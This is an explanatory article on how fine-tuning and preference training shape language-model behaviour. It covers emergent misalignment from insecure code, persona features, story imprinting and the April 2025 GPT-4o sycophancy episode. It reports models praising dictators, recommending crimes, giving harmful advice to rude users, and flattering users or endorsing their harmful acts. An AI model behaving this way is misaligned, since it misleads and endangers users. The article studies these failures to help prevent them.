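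These tests do not measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues chose questions that a strong model had already failed, and say they meant to expose weaknesses, not estimate how common those weaknesses are. The everyday rate could be far lower and still matter to users. An assistant that answers a million requests a day and gets one in a thousand wrong gives a thousand bad answers daily.

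## Why can the same examples teach different lessons?

A model that always recommends driving and a model that considers where the car has to be will both pass the car wash test. Training examples can be ambiguous in the same way. A set of examples usually fits several rules, and the loss is equally low whichever one the model learns. Statisticians say such data underdetermines the rule. The rules give different answers only in situations missing from the examples, where the developer has no labels to reveal the difference.

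### A hundred agreeable conversations

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on 100 conversations. Every user is courteous, every request is reasonable, and the assistant agrees every time. The developer wants the model to learn "agree to reasonable requests", but "agree with courteous people" fits all 100 conversations just as well.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how little these conversations can settle. If R stands for the rule about reasonable requests and C for the rule about courteous people, then

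p(R | data) / p(C | data) = p(R) / p(C) × p(data | R) / p(data | C)

Suppose a model following either rule would agree in each conversation with probability 0.99. The probability of all 100 agreements is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, under both rules. The last fraction therefore equals 1, so the odds don't change. If they were four to one in favour of C before training, they are still four to one afterwards, and would be after another 10,000 conversations of the same kind.

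This picture is simplified, because a neural network does not keep a list of rules and calculate their odds. A model's prior leanings come from pretraining and from which patterns gradient descent can use most easily. Courtesy often shows in the wording, while judging whether a request is reasonable takes understanding of the situation, so training may well favour the easier cue, as with the wolves in the snow.

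The small politeness program confused two requests because its features left out the difference between them. A language model can represent both courtesy and reasonableness, but these 100 conversations never contain one without the other. The developer needs new conversations that contain only one of the two. The table shows what the assistant would do in these missing cases under each of four rules that fit the original data.

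| Rule | Courteous user, unreasonable request | Rude user, reasonable request | Rude user, unreasonable request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to reasonable requests | Decline | Agree | Decline |
| Agree with courteous people | Agree | Decline | Decline |
| Agree with everyone | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Agree only if the user is courteous and the request is reasonable | Decline | Decline | Decline |

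Suppose the developer adds one conversation in which a courteous user asks for something unreasonable and the assistant declines. The refusal has probability 0.99 under R and 0.01 under C, so the odds go from 4 to 1 against R to about 25 to 1 in favour of it. If the user were rude instead, the refusal would not change the odds, because R and C both predict it.

The new conversation also rules out agreeing with everyone, but it still fits the strictest rule in the table, under which rude users never get help. To exclude that rule, the developer has to show the assistant agreeing to a rude user's reasonable request. It takes both kinds of conversation to single out the intended rule.

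Real conversations differ in many more ways, such as length, topic and language. Ten yes-or-no features alone give 1,024 combinations. No developer can write examples for every combination of features that might matter, so what the model learns always depends partly on its prior tendencies.

### Rejecting true facts

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real training data. They studied Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. Its training data is public and includes about 11,000 prompts meant to teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. In around 250 of them, the user asks about an invention that never happened. For example, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the demonstrated response is that he didn't.

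Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't. The examples fit both "reject false claims about inventions" and "reject any question of the form 'When did this person invent that?'"

Murray and colleagues then trained models on different mixtures. Removing false-invention examples reduced the mistake, and so did adding correctly answered questions about real inventions. With every mixture, the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims. Like an example of a courteous user making an unreasonable request, the added questions distinguished between two rules that fit the original examples equally well.

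Some of the accidental patterns would be hard to notice by reading the data. The word "elucidate" appears in it about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses are in one collection of coding problems. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded requests with code that nobody asked for. Murray and colleagues found similar oddities in commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, said that 5+8=13 was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Their method searches for failures, so it does not show how often ordinary users encounter them.

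### Insecure code

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects with no obvious connection to the examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and published a version in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with responses that contained security vulnerabilities. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

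The rate depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. Betley and colleagues had fixed the wider set in advance, so the 6% figure better indicates how far the effect spread.

They also trained a model on the same kind of vulnerable code, but with requests saying that the user wanted it for a security class. The harmful answers to unrelated questions largely disappeared. The responses were nearly identical in both datasets, so the difference must have come from what the requests implied about the code. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a colleague's program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes one for a class is being helpful. Marks and colleagues describe inoculation prompting, a technique based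 on this result. The developer changes the training prompts to ask openly for the bad behaviour, so that producing it is no longer evidence of bad character.

Later experiments mostly confirm the original finding. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on insecure code and on secure code, then had GPT-4o rate their answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100.

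| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code lowered scores the most in all four models, but secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so fine-tuning itself accounts for part of their decline. Results from the classroom control are less consistent. When Nadaf repeated it with a smaller Qwen model, the versions trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the classroom version. These rates are low and come from a single model, but they show that an innocent explanation in the prompt does not always prevent the effect.

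In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect without code, by training models on incorrect advice about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars gave suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

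Harmless examples can also have surprising effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and others from the same group fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. Marks and colleagues report that it then behaved in other ways like someone from the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The training examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "write as a person of that time would".

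### Why does the lesson spread?

The persona selection model is one explanation for both results. Under this model, insecure code is evidence that the Assistant is a malicious or careless character, and old bird names are evidence that it comes from another century.

Wang and colleagues found support for this inside GPT-4o. They compared its internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified a feature they called the "toxic persona", which was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature in the ordinary GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed them. They also trained some models to reason step by step and rewarded them for bad advice, and references to a "bad boy" persona appeared in the reasoning of some of these models.

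Nadaf located a similar structure before any harmful training. He had a Qwen model read the same text twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking those differences throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised its rate of harmful answers to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the structure matters in that model. However, blocking it also prevented the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment does not show how to teach a narrow behaviour without causing broader changes.

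*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The loss of safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that researchers have made too much of evil personas. On their account, harmful training spreads as other training does, mostly to inputs that resemble the examples. They recorded the model's internal activity on the training prompts before fine-tuning and averaged it. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average:

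distance = 1 − cos(activity on the test prompt, average activity on the training prompts)

A distance near zero means the model represents the prompt much as it represents the training prompts. After fine-tuning, answers to closer prompts were more harmful. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean harm always fell as distance rose. This figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and chose the layer of each network that gave the best result.

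They also changed the format of the training sets while keeping the content the same. Bad medical advice became code that returned the same advice, and insecure code became advice on programming. On average, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. An account based on similarity predicts this result, because the test questions were ordinary chat questions, which look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. The result is harder to explain if the model learns only what sort of person would have given the answers.

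To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues instructed ordinary models to be evil. The correlation between distance and the harmfulness of their answers averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the same models after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the −0.08 average combines −0.66 for one model with +0.69 for another. The experiment is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character in every situation. Fine-tuning may still make such a character more likely, particularly in situations that resemble the training data.

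*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment that fits this combined view. Researchers taught models various behaviours while a prefix gave them an unusual persona, such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor". In some runs, they first trained the model to write as it would by default, even under that prefix. The behaviours it learned afterwards were less confined to the persona in all nine conditions. With the "Competitor" persona, a measure of how narrowly one kind of cheating was confined to it fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. A behaviour is apparently more likely to spread beyond a persona if the model learns it while writing in a voice close to its usual one.

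Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. They had models answer a morality questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people, using a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 in 19% of cases before fine-tuning and in 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so a good part of the change comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Costa and Vicente add this damage to the persona explanation rather than replacing it, and a model could both shift towards a worse character and play all its characters more crudely.

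### Learning from people in stories

In all these experiments, the Assistant itself gave the bad code or advice during training. In *Story Imprinting*, Cocola and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Assistant would also pick up behaviour from human characters in stories. They generated 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for help with an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write these stories when asked for a story.

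In most of the stories, both people are polite and the helper gives good advice. In 100 of them, the person asking for help suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, another model played a user in ordinary multi-turn chats about subjects such as cooking, money and home safety. None of the test situations had appeared in the stories.

The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude partway through, and in none where the user stayed polite. The original GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice to rude users 0.3% of the time, and a version trained only on harmless stories did so 0.9% of the time. In one example, the fine-tuned model gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it.

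The 100 stories were the only ones that contained an insult, and in every one the insulted helper gave bad advice. This makes the result less surprising, even though those stories make up less than 2% of the collection. None of the other 5,900 stories contradicted the rule "be helpful until someone insults you". Stories of helpers who stayed honest after an insult might have weakened the lesson, as the questions about real inventions did for Tülu 3.

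The effect also appeared in Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, although the original version of that model sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users as well. It seemed to treat an insult as a rejection of its safe advice and withdraw it. Cocola and colleagues consider this sycophancy rather than sabotage. They found a similar pattern in tests with fixed user messages, which prevented the simulated user from steering the conversation towards bad advice.

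#### A preference for spreadsheets

A second experiment tested whether a model can pick up a preference that no character states. In one set of 4,000 stories, the narration uses body language, such as fingers going eagerly to the keyboard, to suggest that the helper enjoys working on spreadsheets and dislikes giving emotional support. Another set reverses the two preferences, and a third gives no hint of either. The helper gives good advice in all three sets. The researchers used two other models to remove stories in which the narration openly stated a preference.

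After fine-tuning on each set, Kimi-K2.6 had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It also had to choose between logic puzzles and recommending comforting books or films, two activities that the stories did not cover.

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets | Chose logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No hint of a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
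| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The training stories described only posture and movement, in the third person, but the model's own stated choices changed. Copying phrases from the stories would not explain this, because no character says which task they prefer. The liking for spreadsheets carried over strongly to logic puzzles, while the dislike barely did.

#### Which characters count

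Cocola and colleagues also investigated whether some characters have more influence than others. They gave two kinds of character different odd habits. When told not to do something, a helpful character starts talking about bees, while a dismissive character talks about crows. Each kind of character appeared in half of the stories.

After training on the whole collection, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers swapped the habits in half of the runs, so the gap can't come from bees being easier to learn than crows. The gap was smaller, about 30% to 20%, when the other character was a polite person asking for help. The researchers call the Assistant's tendency to take more from characters who resemble it the affinity effect. When instructions made the model dismissive, it showed the dismissive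 character's habit more often, so it had learned both habits.

They then used the effect to find out which people the Assistant resembles. In stories that differed only in the name of a university on a mug, a sweatshirt or a diploma, GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of characters linked to elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of other characters 21.7% of the time. Developers don't train assistants to think of themselves as graduates of elite universities. The researchers suggest that the Assistant's technical expertise may make it resemble such people, or that representing it as one may have helped during post-training, but they have tested neither idea.

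These findings are hard to explain with a simple version of the persona selection model. A story about two humans is not direct evidence about the Assistant's character, and a sudden interest in bees is unlikely to belong to any character in the pretraining data. Cocola and colleagues think it more likely that the model learns a link between an internal state, such as that of a helpful person who has just been insulted, and what comes next. A chat that produces a similar state then produces the same behaviour. Like Li and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment, this account relies on similarity inside the network.

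Cocola and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Their stories are short, artificial and repetitive, and real training data mixes such material with much other text. Simple habits survived when they mixed in ordinary chat data, but a base model picked up much less from its stories when they mixed in text like that used for pretraining. Except in the university stories, where only the name changed, the characters may also have differed in unintended ways, such as tone. The results show that stories can shape an assistant, but they don't show how much the novels and forum posts in actual training data have shaped real assistants.

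### Choosing training examples

A developer who wants an assistant to stay kind under pressure needs examples in which someone puts it under pressure. Thousands of pleasant conversations provide very little evidence of how it should treat a rude user, and a few bad examples may be the only ones that do. The developer should also read the responses together with the requests, because a blunt answer may show honesty if the user asked for criticism and contempt if the user did not. The affinity effect is a reason to check who shows the behaviour too, since good conduct may influence the Assistant less if it comes from a very different character.

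The effects of mistakes in the data are sometimes easy to repair. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. They also found that models trained on human-written data became broadly misaligned only if the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned. Ordinary data with a few flaws is therefore less dangerous than the most dramatic experiments suggest.

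It would be better to predict a harmful lesson before training. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are one way to attempt this. Researchers instruct a model to be evil and then to be kind, and subtract its average internal activity in the kind condition from that in the evil one:

persona vector = average activity (evil) − average activity (kind)

A developer can run proposed training examples through the model and check how far the model's activity points along this vector. The same procedure works for sycophancy and other traits. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that shifts along such directions predict changes in behaviour.

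Li and colleagues' distance measure can also be used before training, but only if the developer already knows or suspects that the dataset is harmful, because it predicts which prompts such a dataset will affect most. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the test questions or added random tokens, distance no longer predicted the changes in harmfulness. A direction they had fitted to the misaligned models' answers did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75, but finding it requires training a misaligned model first.

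Researchers can get some warning of a problem once training has begun. Wang and colleagues sometimes detected one through their toxic persona feature before it appeared in their tests of the model's answers. Nadaf found that the direction of the first training step predicted how much the model's preference for harmful answers would later change on different questions, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But most of this correlation reflected how easily any training changed the model's preference on each question, so the direction of the first step does not reliably distinguish harmful data from harmless data.

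Mukherjee and colleagues looked at how behaviour on the training topic relates to behaviour on other topics after fine-tuning. They trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice and found that the two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The numbers α and β depend on the pair of topics. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.8, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs about 31% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, the figure for home repairs would be about 62%.

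When fitted to all the models but one and used to predict that model's behaviour, the relationship typically accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in sycophancy. This can help developers estimate how far a known problem has spread, but they first have to train the model and measure its behaviour on the original topic.

Sycophancy spread especially easily. Models that flattered users on legal questions did so about as often on subjects they had not been trained on, such as finance and sport. Training only the last few layers of the network reduced the spread of unsafe advice but made little difference to the spread of sycophancy. A developer therefore can't assume that a few flattering answers about one subject in the training data will affect only that subject.

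Screening also depends on knowing what to look for. A reviewer who checked the spreadsheet stories for bad advice would have passed all of them, because the advice was good. A persona vector measures only a trait somebody has thought to test for, and few developers would think to test for a dislike of spreadsheets.

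## Why can training an assistant to be pleasant make it less truthful?

Models fine-tuned on correct answers written in a kind tone have made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users who were wrong, even though a reviewer would approve those answers. Researchers call the second fault sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice.

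A model can learn sycophancy by imitating demonstrations, even if every demonstration is accurate. It can also learn it in preference training, if the people who rate its responses like being told they are right.

### Training on warmer answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of imitation. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style. They told GPT-4o to leave every fact unchanged, add reassurance, acknowledge and validate the user's feelings, and write as if to a trusted friend. These instructions appear in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

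The team then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and a Qwen model. They asked each original model and its warm version the same questions with known answers, 125 about conspiracy theories and 500 on each of the other subjects. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked a sample of the grades.

| Subject of the questions | Increase in wrong answers |
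|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

After adjusting for differences between the models and the subjects, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the rate of wrong answers rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. This is a large increase, because the original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the subject. Relative to each subject's original error rate, the average increase was 60%.

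The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives examples in its summary. When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax. A warm model might reply that it's fascinating how coughing can sometimes bring relief. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, it might invite the user to explore an intriguing piece of history together.

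The team also added a sentence about the user to each question. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The suggestion made the original models less accurate too, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than theirs. When the user both stated a false belief and expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points, compared with 6.8 in the same analysis when the user did neither.

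A model could learn to give wrong answers from correct ones if the users in the training conversations seldom said anything false. The rewritten replies would then fit the rule "acknowledge the user's feelings" and the rule "tell the user they are right" equally well. Ibrahim and colleagues also suspect that pretraining plays a part. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship, and in Brown and Levinson's terms a contradiction threatens the hearer's positive face, the wish to be approved of. A model trained on human writing may therefore associate a kind voice with avoiding contradiction, and fine-tuning it to sound kind would bring out both. The larger gap for sad users fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly.

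### Was warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer relying on these tests would have seen little sign of a problem. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

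The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

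This shows that the style of the replies matters, but it compares warm replies only with cold ones, not with the original replies. Training on direct answers may have improved the cold models and hidden some harm from training on the conversations themselves. The cold version of GPT-4o was also trained more gently, because it needed a lower learning rate to stay stable.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compares models trained on the same data from ShareGPT, the collection of conversations that Ibrahim and colleagues used, and attributes much of the decline to distribution shift rather than to the warm rewriting. Distribution shift here means that the new training text differs from what the model would normally write, so fine-tuning pulls the model away from its usual answers, whatever the tone of that text. The ShareGPT replies came from early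 versions of ChatGPT, and a newer model could lose accuracy just by imitating them.

The 7.43-point increase therefore measures the effect of the whole procedure, and warmth probably accounts for only part of it. Warmth probably did contribute, because a general loss of accuracy would not easily explain why the gap widened when users were sad.

The *Nature* article's opening summary gives a much higher range, with warm models' error rates 10 to 30 points above those of the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at this range. All four subject averages are below 10 points, so it must refer only to the models and conditions with the largest effects, such as questions from a sad user who also states a false belief. For a plain question, 7.43 points is the better estimate.

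Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, had a smaller and less consistent effect. But when the user stated a false belief, accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama.

The experiment may overstate or understate the problem in real products. Large developers use more elaborate training, and users may rarely combine a factual question with an emotion and a false belief. But companies that make companion apps may train on far more intimate conversations than the experiment did. The factual questions also leave out most personal advice, where warmth matters more and there is often no agreed answer.

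### How preference training amplifies flattery

Preference training can produce sycophancy without any warm demonstrations, because a reward model learns whatever raters tend to favour. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two responses into the probability that a rater will prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the function that turned scores into probabilities in the politeness program. Only the difference between the rewards matters.

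Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. Response A praises the plan and response B points out the flaw. Of 100 raters, 55 prefer A and 45 prefer B. The reward model's scores for the two responses, r_A and r_B, match this split when r_A − r_B is ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

The next stage trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting behaviour. If π₀(y) is the probability of response y before this stage and π(y) is its probability afterwards, training tries to maximise

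average reward − β × Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved. The number β sets the penalty for moving, so a small β lets the reward dominate. The probabilities that maximise this quantity are

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Dividing the results by their total gives the probabilities, as before. With only two possible responses, the formula becomes a rule about odds:

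odds of A after training = odds of A before × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

If A and B were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, training raises the odds of A to exp(0.2007 / 0.1), or about 7.4 to 1. The trained model flatters the user 88% of the time, although only 55% of raters preferred the flattering response.

| β | Share of flattering responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
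| 0.05 | 98% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. As β falls, a slight majority turns into a fixed habit.

The starting odds also matter. If the model had a 1% chance of flattering before training, multiplying the odds by the same 7.4 would raise that chance only to about 7%. A model that is sure of the correct answer is therefore harder to push into agreement than one that is unsure.

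The example assumes that there are only two responses, that the reward model matches the raters' choices exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and training stops short of the optimum. The example also assumes that the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which requires a single score for each response to explain every comparison.

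*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the case of many possible responses. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of preference training, and the paper's β is the inverse of the one used here. The paper proves that training increases sycophancy when, among the responses the model already tends to give, agreeing with a user's false belief goes together with high reward. When training pressure is weak, comparing the average reward of the agreeing responses with that of the correcting ones is enough to tell whether sycophancy will increase.

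Raters can prefer flattery in most comparisons even when its average reward is lower. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of responses, each with one that agrees and one that corrects. In nine pairs they prefer agreement by 55 to 45, which gives it a log-odds lead of 0.20 each time. In the tenth, the agreeing response is so bad that they reject it by 95 to 5, a gap of −2.94. The average gap is −0.11, so mild training would make the model slightly less sycophantic. Under stronger training, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh the average and make the model more sycophantic instead.

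Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

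To test whether this predicted behaviour, they had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on what the raters reward.

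Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this bias will be stronger when users rate replies to their own messages, since they are likely to still believe any mistake they wrote, but this has not been tested. If they are right, ratings from an assistant's own users are riskier to train on than ratings from independent contractors.

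They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the business plan example, a penalty of 0.20 on the flattering response would cancel its advantage and leave the odds unchanged. This would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but it would not remove existing sycophancy. The penalty also requires a program that reliably detects agreement, which can be as subtle as a choice of which facts to mention. A model trained against a faulty detector could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

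### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a version trained on its users' ratings. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI already used rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

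A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest response 0.3 more reward than a flattering one, while users' clicks give the flattering response 0.5 more. If the main signal is weighted 0.9 and the clicks 0.1, the honest response leads by 0.27 − 0.05, or 0.22. If β is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to give either response before training, it now flatters about 10% of the time. If the signals stay the same but each is weighted 0.5, the flattering response leads by 0.25 − 0.15, or 0.10, and the model flatters 73% of the time.

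In OpenAI's tests before release, the update mostly did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had liked it.

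By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy. It measured whether people liked the responses, which was also what the new reward had trained the model to achieve, so a sycophantic model would be expected to do well. The testers could notice a problem because they judged how the model ought to behave as well as whether they enjoyed its replies.

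In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and planned to give more to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and nobody outside the company can check it. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

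### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

Whether someone treated a friend badly can't be looked up the way the capital of France can. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy in advice on such questions in a paper published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models three sets of messages: general requests for advice, statements describing harmful or deceitful acts, and posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only forum posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault.

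According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did, on average, across general requests and forum posts, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. One user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution".

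The 49% figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives separate figures of 48% for the general requests and 51% for the forum posts. The 51% cannot be a proportional increase, because the team selected forum posts for which the human rate of endorsement was zero. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that human answers to the general requests endorsed the user 39% of the time and that the models' rate was 47 points higher. The models therefore took the user's side in about 86% of the replies that took a clear position.

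That last condition matters because the team excluded replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's actions, which left about 885 of the 3,027 general requests for a typical model. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than most people are with a friend.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how such advice affects people. In one experiment in the preprint, 804 participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict they read about, then received a response that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The published study had more than 2,400 participants in total.

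In the live conversations, participants who talked to the supportive version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were than those who talked to the critical version. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They nevertheless rated the quality of its responses 9% higher, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Participants described the two versions as objective at about the same rate, so many apparently did not notice the flattery.

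The experiment compared a model that always took the participant's side with one that always took the other side. Neither is a good adviser, and participants may have preferred the supportive model partly because they disliked unfair criticism. A version that weighed both sides might have been just as popular. The study also measured what people intended to do after one short conversation, not whether they went on to apologise.

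Even so, the result explains why user ratings are a risky guide for training. A rating collected at the end of a conversation records how the advice felt to the user and leaves out its effect on other people, such as a friend who never got an apology. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little commercial reason to correct a fault that makes people come back.

### Can an assistant be both warm and accurate?

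People have good reasons to want a kind assistant. Someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis may take in more from a gentle explanation than from a list of survival rates. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of how chatbots may contribute to delusions, warns about the feeling of being understood and validated, but it also cites evidence that people who use chatbots for their mental health find kind, validating conversations a positive experience. A developer who removed all warmth to prevent sycophancy would take away something many users value.

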